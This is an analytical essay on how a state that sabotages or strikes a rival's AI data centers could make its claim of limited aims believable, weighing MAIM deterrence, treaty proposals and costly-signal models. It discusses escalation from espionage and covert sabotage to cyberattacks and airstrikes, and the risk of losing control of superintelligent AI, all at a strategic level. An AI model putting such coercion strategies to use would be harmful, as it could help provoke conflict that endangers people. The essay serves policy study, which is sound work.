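# Reciprocal Self-Restraint by a State That Coerces a Rival's AI Development

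## What does it mean to coerce a rival's AI program with limited aims?

A state coerces a rival's AI program when it uses denial, sabotage, threats or force to make the rival stop or slow the work. The coercing state may claim that its aims are limited, meaning that it wants certain AI work to stop but does not want to dominate anyone. Strategists have argued for about a century over whether to believe such claims about battleships, poison gas or nuclear weapons, and since 2025 they have had to ask the same question about AI.

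In a simple case, state A disables a third of the computing hardware in state B's largest AI data center. Within hours, A's government admits responsibility and says B was close to building a system that nobody could be sure of controlling. It says it wants a pause and will do nothing more if B agrees to one. That same week, A's companies continue training their next models.

B's leaders now have to decide what A wants. A may mean what it says, or its talk of danger may be cover for a bid for dominance, an attempt to gain an advantage so large that rivals could no longer resist or recover. B can't tell from what A has done so far, because A would have hit the data center, spoken of safety and kept training either way. A pause would set B back some time if A's aims are limited, but if A is after dominance, a pause is close to the worst thing B could agree to, and B would do better to rebuild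 in secret, harden its sites or strike back. So even a coercer that cares only about results has a reason to want B to believe its aims are limited.

### Two fears about a rival's AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work to build their successors. That work requires compute, the processing power of specialized chips, which developers gather by the thousand in data centers. Many leaders of the big AI companies believe that scaling laws will continue to hold, so that models will keep improving predictably as developers add model size, data and compute. If they are right, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field) could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are more skeptical. Compute also gives a coercer a physical target, unlike research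 ideas.

The strategists worry most about intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. AI already assists with AI research, but people are still needed to do it. A state that achieved recursion first might widen its lead every month, since each generation of systems could speed up work on the next.

The best-known proposal for stopping such a state is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described it in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue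 that rivals will preventively sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, and that states which expect this will hold back. They also call for the United States to stay competitive in AI.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in Time by the same authors, gives an example of what might drive a state to such sabotage. If Beijing pulled ahead of the American laboratories and came close to recursion, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. The essay adds that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably do the same if America were the one getting close. In most of this example, the state acts because it fears its rival will succeed. But the essay also says that American security would be in danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control" of what it was building, which adds a separate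 fear that the rival will lose control.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give loss of control far more weight. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, they regard it as the default outcome of building superintelligence in the near term and think it would likely end in human extinction. They argue that the field does not know how to steer such systems, whichever country's laboratories build them.

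It matters which of these fears moved A. If A struck because B might lose control of its system, A's own training runs carry the same kind of danger, unless A can show that it is much more careful. If A struck because B might succeed, its decision to keep training makes sense, but it is also what B would expect of a state that wants to dominate. In either case, A's continued training counts against its declaration.

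### Threats and assurances

Coercion, strictly speaking, means influencing the target's choices. Destroying a rival's chips delays its AI program for a while whatever the rival thinks about it, but the rival can buy more chips, so the delay will last only if it decides not to.

Strategists since the economist Thomas Schelling have distinguished two ways of influencing that decision: deterrence, which tries to prevent an act that has not begun, and compellence, which tries to stop or reverse one that has. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterrence has failed once the coercer has to use force, whereas compellence can involve a limited amount of it.

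A's strike on B is compellence, because B was already training its system and A wants it to stop. MAIM, by contrast, is a theory of deterrence, in which the threat is supposed to keep states from ever starting recursion. A critic might doubt that this distinction would hold in practice, and Lonergan gives grounds for that doubt.

She questions whether a state could define reliable signs that a rival is nearing the tipping point. She also points out that the idea treats development as something a state either is or is not doing. AI research has no such starting point. A threat meant to deter recursion would target a program that had been running for years, and B would see it as a demand to give something up.

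Every threat also needs an assurance, a promise that the coercer will show restraint if the target complies, and the target has to believe it. A victim has no reason to pay a blackmailer who will publish the letters anyway. Lonergan, following Schelling, lists this assurance among the conditions of successful deterrence, along with clear communication and a credible threat.

For AI, that condition has two parts. B needs to believe that A will not strike again once B has paused, and that A will not use the pause to gain a lead B cannot close. In the second case, complying could harm B even if A never strikes again. A matching limit, meaning a restriction on the coercer's own frontier AI that corresponds to the one it imposes on the target, mainly addresses the worry about A's lead. It does much less about a repeat attack, because a state that has frozen its own AI work still has its hackers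 and missiles.

### From export denial to physical strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks. They treat export controls separately, as a way to keep chips from dangerous actors, but a target feels those as pressure too. The steps differ in how much they slow the target and in what the coercer can credibly say while using them.

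- Export denial means refusing to sell the target advanced chips, or the tools to make them, and pressing other suppliers to refuse as well. It is slow and public, and it already happens. German Gref, who heads Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers, called the difficulty of buying modern processors the biggest reason for Russia's lag, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.
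- Espionage slows nothing by itself. The coercer needs it to learn how close the target has come to recursion, and the target may reasonably suspect that the spies are also stealing research for the coercer's own program.
- Covert sabotage damages the target's work without any admission. That lowers the risk of a public crisis, but a state can hardly offer terms for an attack that it denies making.
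- An open cyberattack disables systems and carries a signature, so the coercer can attach a demand and a promise to it.
- A physical strike destroys equipment or buildings. Nobody can miss it, and it is the level most likely to start a war.

Barnett and Scher see a further difficulty in any regime that rests on such threats, because security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out thieves and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. They think visibility is probably high today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They mention "credible non-aggression", another name for the assurance problem, as one of the things that might lead from such a world to a verified agreement.

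Physical strikes have nevertheless entered the policy debate. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers, while weighing the risk of general war. These include strikes before China has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks.

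### Has any state done it?

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of a state striking a rival's frontier AI program to slow it, though successful covert sabotage might never come to light. Some recent events look similar enough that this claim needs defending.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centers in eleven days. They struck three sites of the technology company Yandex between October 8 and 11, a Sberbank site on October 14, and a site serving the social network VKontakte four days later, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The Yandex sites housed all three of its working supercomputers. The Reuters report carried by KSL described the attacks as "appearing to target" Moscow's AI ambitions. The facilities held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repair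 could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Kyiv gave a different reason, which was retaliation. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying "We hit back" after the first Yandex strike. Russian forces had by then damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine. Russia's Defense Ministry justified those attacks by saying that two of the sites supplied internet service to Ukrainian troops, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), so Moscow's stated reason was not AI either. Retaliation may not have been Ukraine's only reason, and its planners may well have been pleased to set back Russian AI. But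 Zelensky named no AI work that Russia should stop and offered nothing in return for stopping it, so Russia had no claim of limited aims to believe or doubt.

Russia is not at the frontier either. Sberbank puts its lag behind the United States and China at up to nine months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts the country's lag at as much as three to five years. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race.

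Iran comes closer to coercion. Its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October its security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. The warning is a textbook deterrent threat, but its aim is to prevent a war, not to slow anyone's AI.

In the Russian case, Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both ordinary cloud services and AI. The attacks interrupted payments, email and ride-hailing, and reportedly forced arbitration courts to postpone sessions. If A hit a site like that, even with limited aims, B's citizens would lose services that had nothing to do with frontier AI, and B's leaders would have to take A's word that the training cluster was the only target.

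### The claim to test

The idea that a coercer must restrain itself to be believed contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The necessity claim is that B will not believe A's aims are limited unless A accepts a matching limit. The sufficiency claim is that B will believe this if A does accept one. Taken literally, each claim could be refuted by a single counterexample, so it is more useful to ask how much a matching limit changes B's estimate of what A wants, and what else B would need to see.

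The main support for the necessity claim is reasoning about what a state bent on dominance would refuse to give up. The claim can also be tested against the history of the nuclear powers, which have spent decades asking other states to forgo weapons they keep themselves. If some other kind of assurance has persuaded a target while the coercer kept building, the claim is too strong.

The most informative cases for judging whether self-restraint is enough to reassure a target are those in which the coercer had already renounced the weapon it wanted to take away, as happened with chemical and biological arms. If targets still suspected a bid for dominance, giving up the same weapon was not enough. It also matters whether the target could check the coercer's restraint, because a target has little reason to be reassured by a limit it cannot see. The disarmament promises of 1919 and 1946 test a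 weaker form of restraint, since they show only how far a pledge reassures a target before anyone has carried it out.

All of this evidence comes by analogy, and a target's response doesn't by itself show whether it believed the assurance. It may comply out of fear without believing it, or believe it and still refuse because it wants the technology for its own sake. The second possibility matters more for AI than for nerve gas. Lonergan, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, likens AI more to electricity than to nuclear weapons, and a state that limits its frontier AI gives up civilian uses as well as military ones. A coercer that accepted a matching limit would give up both too.

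## What do deterrence proposals say about the coercer's own AI?

The MAIM proposal asks the coercer to give up much less than that. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, considers a voluntary moratorium on hazardous AI work and rejects it. The paper argues that militaries want the very capabilities a moratorium would forbid, which makes "reciprocal restraint implausible", and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Under the regime it goes on to describe, state A can sabotage state B's program but still faces limits on what it builds itself, and those limits don't rely on A's word.

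### Restraint by mutual vulnerability

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the ban on seeking an AI monopoly also applies to the state making the threats, because each state can sabotage recursive AI self-improvement in the other's data centers. This requires no signed agreement, but it works only while both states keep that ability.

For that reason, MAIM's supporters want data centers to stay open to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. More developed versions of the regime add inspections and off-switches under joint control.

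Barnett and Scher compare this kind of arrangement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Each country stayed exposed to retaliation, so each had a reason not to attack first. If A cannot shield its data centers, it has a similar reason not to start a recursion.

The comparison also shows that such a limit covers little. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses, and a separate agreement of the same year froze the number of missile launchers, yet both superpowers went on adding warheads. Similarly, the owner of an exposed data center can use it to train any system that rivals are willing to tolerate. The owner could also end that exposure later, just as the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Hendrycks and Khoja expect proper defenses to take a lot of time and effort and to slow the AI work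 itself, so B would probably get some warning if A decided to protect its sites.

### Does staying competitive fit with holding back?

The chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* on American economic and military competitiveness fits awkwardly with a threat to sabotage rivals' AI, but the two are compatible on paper because MAIM's main limit is on recursion, not on frontier AI in general. A could train larger models, sell them and build them into its weapons, as long as people still did a real share of the research. In the earlier example, A kept training after its strike but might not have crossed any line that MAIM sets for it.

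MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the institute where Barnett and Scher work, points out that frontier capabilities advance broadly. A company trying to build the best programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. A state that followed the competitiveness chapter would therefore keep moving toward the activity it threatens others for starting. Hendrycks has answered that a recursion would involve thousands of AIs working for months, and that rivals could see it and disrupt it. That may be true of the recursion itself, but during the years of work leading up to it, B would have trouble telling from outside whether A's programs were for selling software or for automating research.

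MAIM's designers don't want the standoff to end with A's victory. They write that if humanity ever attempts a recursion, it should do so in a controlled setting after long preparation, not under competitive pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a hoped-for path in which the United States and China raise their capabilities slowly together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. That outcome includes restraint by A, and if A is ahead, its main reason to accept restraint is B's ability to do damage.

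### Self-defense as a route to agreement

In a sharp early criticism from RAND, an American research organization, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive" (*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Hendrycks and Khoja quote this phrase and reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is defending itself and the balance of power.

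Self-defense may or may not answer a charge of hypocrisy, but it does not by itself limit A, since a state can act in self-defense and then resume its own bid. The argument works for A only if A is not making such a bid, and B cannot assume that. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. By the same reasoning, B would find little reassurance in A's claim that it struck only to keep the balance.

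They also liken MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison captures the preemption but not the mutual threat, because the United States kept its own nuclear arsenal throughout and Iran had no comparable way of disabling it. If AI coercion worked the same way, MAIM would not restrain the coercer as it is supposed to.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat of sabotage could lead to a better outcome. States that distrust each other won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and they won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, which the threat provides. Inspections could then supplement spying, and states could agree on more precise limits and enforce them. Hendrycks and Khoja call for multilateral transparency, so A's sites would presumably be open to inspection too.

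MIRI says this reasoning is circular. A cannot credibly threaten to strike when B crosses a line unless A can detect the crossing, and A may not be able to detect it without the inspections that the threat was meant to secure. MIRI suggests that A would have to threaten something other than the dangerous project, perhaps assets unrelated to AI, and notes that states have reason to resist this sort of blackmail. An offer of inspections on both sides would look less like blackmail, but A would have to make it before gaining the leverage.

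Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. By the same reasoning, B could conclude that A has belligerent intentions if A demanded access to B's data centers while moving its own underground.

### How well would a counter-threat restrain the coercer?

Rehman and colleagues raised another objection, which bears directly on matching limits. They argued that a state that wants superintelligence loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged, because its program ends either way. The threat of sabotage would then give B little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that threats would still help by steering B away from the riskiest methods and making it spend money on defenses.

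The RAND objection is much more serious if A keeps building. If B halts alone, it loses its program and falls behind A, just as it would if A sabotaged it. If A also halts, B still loses its program but keeps its relative position, so halting is clearly better for B than being sabotaged.

Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But he thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would likely agree to constrain itself in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make a deal easier. He estimates around a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and around a 25% chance that the whole chain of events would slow AI by at least six months.

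I expect the willingness he describes would depend on what China feared. It would have reason to hold back its own AI development whatever the Americans did next if it feared any superintelligence, but it might lose interest in the exchange once its sabotage had worked if it feared only an American one.

Simulations provide a little evidence. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept building AI, but more slowly. MIRI adds that it had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development. The sample is small, and players may not act as governments would.

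A stronger coercer might also escape the counter-threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument for MAIM as ending in a settlement that constrains both nations. They explain why the United States might refuse to settle. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, harden its data centers and hide its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination, and say it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. They add that the United States may not want to give up a potential bid for dominance.

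If A took that course, it could go on sabotaging B while B could no longer do the same to A. A would not be breaking any agreement, because it never made one. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on the essay suggested that rivals threaten anyone who tries to build a large underground data center. That might work between equals, but it requires B to risk a war over a construction site, and B may be unable to do so after just losing a third of its hardware to A's sabotage.

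Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful that states would restrain themselves. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they describe a racing state as one that avoids slowing its own frontier AI and tries to slow its competitors'. A state that strikes its rival and keeps training fits that description. They don't count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence also slows the deterring state's own development.

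They set out the incentives in a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. On the view they oppose, two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1, to account for the dangers of a race and the chance that rivals would steal or sabotage a leader's models. With these payoffs, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

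That result is weaker than it may look. A state now gets 3 whether it races alone or both states hold back, and if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0). The table gives A a reason to accept restraint if it trusts B to hold back, but it gives B no independent evidence that A has accepted restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that sabotage can stop progress in algorithms and hardware, which may eventually make huge data centers unnecessary for advances beyond the current frontier. The threat of sabotage to A's exposed sites would therefore restrain A only while it needed those sites.

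### Treaties that bind their enforcers

Other proposals start with a limit on AI development and add force to enforce it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in Time for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. This threat is more violent than most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, but the states carrying it out would have stopped their own frontier work.

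Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work this idea out in detail for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the rules, and both countries would have to follow them. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit would bar both countries from training runs as large as some their companies have already completed. By the figures the paper cites, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

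The coalition would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, control chip exports, use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. It would need coercion because the leading countries could achieve little alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They accept that the agreement would give up the American lead.

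The enforcers would still have more control than other countries over the agreement that binds them all. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing it, so that it can respond quickly. States can also change the training limits after the agreement takes effect. A country outside the council could therefore worry that the enforcers would later raise the limit for themselves, even if they obey the same limit today.

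MAIM could develop into something like this. Barnett and Scher suggest that states under threat of sabotage could dismantle data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This would lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond what others permit. MIRI wants to draw the red line earlier for a similar reason, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. An earlier line is easier to monitor, but it would require a leading coercer to give up far more, since A has already built much of what the line would forbid.

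### Where the proposals stand

Some proposals place no restraint on the leading state. Scher and colleagues describe one family of plans as racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as examples. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also place no limit on American progress, but their aim is to make a race less dangerous through resilience. Their strategy does not depend on forcing a rival to stop, so it creates no limit for the United States to match. Their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr has since proposed an alternative to preventive threats that does include mutual restraint.

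| Proposal | Limit on the coercer's own AI | What holds the coercer to it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Explicit, and the same as the target's | Verification and the other members |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Explicit, for all signatories | The other signatories |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No recursion or bid for monopoly | The target's ability to sabotage it, with inspections later |
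| Racing ahead while slowing opponents | None | Nothing |

MAIM's place in the table depends on the target. China could plausibly strike back against the United States, so Washington would be constrained even without a written agreement. A country without serious cyber forces or long-range missiles would have no such protection, and for that country MAIM could be hard to distinguish from a strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Even a capable target would learn less about A's intentions from its restraint under MAIM than it might hope, because a state determined to dominate would also hold back for as long as it expected to be sabotaged.

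## Why might accepting the same limits make limited aims believable?

B might learn more about A's aims from a limit that A accepts freely than from restraint under threat of sabotage. The argument for this has four steps:

1. B will comply with A's demand only if it expects compliance to make it safer than defiance.
2. A's strike can't give B that expectation, since A would have struck whether it wanted to slow a dangerous technology or to dominate.
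3. A limit on A's own frontier AI would cost A more if it wanted to dominate.
4. A is therefore more likely to accept the limit if its aims are limited, and B should treat acceptance as evidence that they are.

Political scientists have evidence for the first two steps, though it comes from disputes unrelated to AI. The third step is easier to doubt.

### Compliance has to make the target safer

The first step restates the need for an assurance. Schelling (1966) thought this need was harder to meet in compellence than in deterrence, and warned that someone who backs up a mile on command has to wonder whether he will be ordered to back up another. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote this warning and argue that later scholars largely neglected assurances because each superpower's restraint seemed obvious during the Cold War. B likewise has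 to wonder whether, if it pauses training, the next demand might be to give up its remaining chips.

American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the political scientist Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Pauly argues that scholars who blame the failures on weak or unconvincing threats overlook assurance. He studied South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, which all came under pressure over nuclear weapons programs. Drawing on archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, he concludes that concessions were more closely tied to whether governments believed the assurances than to whether they believed the threats.

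After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its program and admitted inspectors, but its leaders came to think that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he defied the inspectors. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq made him more suspicious. The two governments reassured him partly by sharing what their spies already knew about his nuclear program, so he could see that confessing would not give them new grounds to punish him.

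Four cases are too few to show how often assurance decides the outcome, and one of them is partial evidence that coercion can work without it. In 2003 Iran curtailed its weapons work under severe military threats, although nobody had tried to assure it. It also moved some of the work underground.

None of these bargains required the coercer to give up its own nuclear weapons. Libya therefore shows that a coercer can sometimes reassure a target without accepting a matching limit. But Qaddafi mainly feared an attack. B also fears falling permanently behind during the pause, and even a believable promise not to attack would not address that fear.

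That fear makes assurance more necessary. In Kydd and McManus's (2017) model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise go to war. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that this can happen when the thing in dispute is a source of power, so whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next dispute. Frontier AI fits that description better than most disputed territory does.

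### Why a strike is poor evidence of limited aims

Suppose that before the strike, B thought there was a 50% chance that A's aims were limited. If A would have struck whether it had limited aims or sought dominance, B's estimate should stay at 50%. But if a limited A would strike in half of such situations and a dominance-seeking A in four-fifths of them, B should lower its estimate to about 38%.

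The strike also makes A's promises harder to believe. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The things a coercer does to make its threat credible undermine its promise not to punish a target that complies. A disabled a third of the hardware in B's largest data center, so B knows that A could reach the building again. Cebul and colleagues note that after American forces crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950, Mao decided that a war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed its later promises of restraint.

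Strong states have particular trouble making limited aims believable. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) asks why coercive demands often fail even though states usually make them of much weaker adversaries. In Sechser's model, giving in damages the target's reputation and may invite further demands, so it can make sense to resist even a much stronger state. A challenger that understood this could offer a side payment or ask for less. Sechser later found that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has a history of aggression toward them or can project power well. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does and so gains nothing by giving in.

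They tested the effect of power in a survey experiment in March 2018. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025, when China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. The survey randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. It also randomly varied whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had gone back to press Vietnam for more.

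Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about two-fifths of a point on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the assurance by about a fifth of a point. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority still helped China on balance, because respondents were less willing to resist when China was stronger.

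The participants were members of the public reacting to an imaginary crisis, and the restraint they read about was keeping a bargain, not giving up a weapon. Still, the result suggests that A could become more believable without becoming less frightening. A matching limit might do this, since it would leave A's means of attack intact.

### What could the target learn from a matching limit?

Political scientists call an act a costly signal if it reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send one. A state can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example on mobilizing troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Yoder points out that an honest state doesn't have to lose anything by sending the signal, as long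 as a dishonest one would lose enough to deter it.

A matching limit looks promising by that standard. A would give up some commercial and military uses of AI even if it only wants to slow a dangerous technology, and it would also give up its chance of dominance if that is its aim. But if A does want to dominate, it could avoid all of these losses by accepting the limit and cheating.

Whether B learns anything from A's acceptance depends on how likely B is to catch cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. B again starts with even odds that A's aims are limited. Either kind of A gains 4 if B believes it. A limited A loses 1 by keeping to the limit, so it gains 3 overall and accepts. A dominance seeker that accepts and cheats avoids that loss but loses 10 if B catches it. If B catches cheats with probability *d*, the dominance seeker can expect to gain 4 − 10*d*, so it benefits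 from imitating an honest state as long as *d* is below 0.4. In that range both kinds of A accept, and B's estimate stays at 50%. Above 0.4 only a limited A accepts, so B can be sure of its aims.

A state seeking dominance probably gains more from B's trust than a state with limited aims does, because it can use B's pause to build a lead that B will never close. If that trust is worth 8 to it, its expected gain from imitating a limited state is 8 − 10*d*, where *d* is the chance that B catches it cheating. B therefore has to catch more than 80% of cheats before imitation has an expected loss.

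| Chance that B catches a cheat | Cheat's expected gain if trust is worth 4 | Cheat's expected gain if trust is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | −2 | 2 |
| 90% | −5 | −1 |

In practice, B wouldn't know how much a dominance seeker hoped to gain. Suppose B thinks that half of dominance seekers would gain 4 and half would gain 8. A 60% chance of detection would deter only those who would gain 4, so A's acceptance of the limits would raise B's estimate of the probability that A's aims are limited from one-half to two-thirds. That is useful evidence, but B might not want to risk its future on it.

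B can't conclude much if A refuses. In the example, an A with limited aims would also refuse if the limit lowered its payoff by more than 4. Yoder thinks this is a common problem with reassurance, because the available gestures often leave even a well-meaning state more vulnerable. A might worry that B would cheat, or that a third country would overtake them both. States can show resolve more easily, since they can often find signals that don't hurt a determined state. If A accepts, B also has to consider why. If A's companies had run short of electricity or chips, even an A that sought dominance would give up very little by accepting a cap on training.

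A matching limit could also help in a way that doesn't depend on revealing A's aims. Cebul and colleagues, drawing on Robert Powell's 2006 work, note that states can end up at war even when neither is uncertain about the other. If a deal would make one side much stronger, that side will later gain by breaking its promises, and the other may prefer to fight while it still can. A pause by B alone would create this commitment problem, because A would keep advancing. If both sides pause, the balance of power stays roughly where it was, and A gains no new power that it must promise not to use. B benefits whatever A secretly wants, provided A keeps the limit.

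### Could a dominance seeker simply pay the price?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most serious reason to doubt that a limit would distinguish the two kinds of coercer. Liam Patell, of the research organization GovAI, and Oliver Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. They leave aside proposals to refrain from developing superintelligence, so they don't assess matching limits themselves, but their analysis of costs applies to any gesture meant to show restraint.

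They take their list of costs from Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, who expanded Fearon's pair to four by asking when a state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does afterward. Applied to A, the four would look like this:

- A sunk cost is one that A pays now and cannot recover, such as scrapping a cluster of advanced chips.
- An installment cost is one that A will pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a permanent office for foreign inspectors.
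- A tied-hands cost falls on A only if it breaks its word. The usual example is the damage to its reputation after a public promise.
- A reducible cost is one that A pays now and gets back if it keeps its word, like a deposit.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". High costs of every kind made the threat more believable, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Quek was testing threats, not promises of restraint, and nobody in his scenario had to worry that X might soon be able to take whatever it wanted. Patell and Guest think that this worry makes two of the four costs nearly useless.

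Suppose A uses a sunk cost to signal limited aims, war would cost A 5, and dominance is worth 8 to a dominance seeker. A state with limited aims will pay up to 5 for a gesture that persuades B not to start a war. A dominance seeker will pay up to 13, because the gesture spares it the war and lets it go on to dominate. Any price that would deter the dominance seeker is therefore far more than a state with limited aims would pay, and B learns nothing from seeing A pay less. The gap grows with the value of dominance. Patell and Guest prove the general result and show that installment costs fail in the same way. If A scrapped a cluster of chips but stayed free to buy more, B would have no reason to conclude that A's aims were limited.

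Tied-hands and reducible costs work better, because A incurs the cost, or loses its deposit, only if it breaks its word. But in the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. They call the main obstacle the power shift problem: a penalty that looks heavy today may mean little to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which a dominant state might not care about.

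In the worked example, the penalty of 10 must represent all of these consequences. If dominance is worth 12, A will cheat even if B is certain to catch it. A will also cheat if dominance is worth 8 and the penalty has shrunk to 7 by the time A would incur it.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. B therefore has to guess what A will want once it has the power to act. In their model, B should refrain from war only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from subjection to A. If B would lose 5 from war and 50 from subjection, it can tolerate a risk of at most 10%. If it would lose 500 from subjection, it can tolerate at most 1%.

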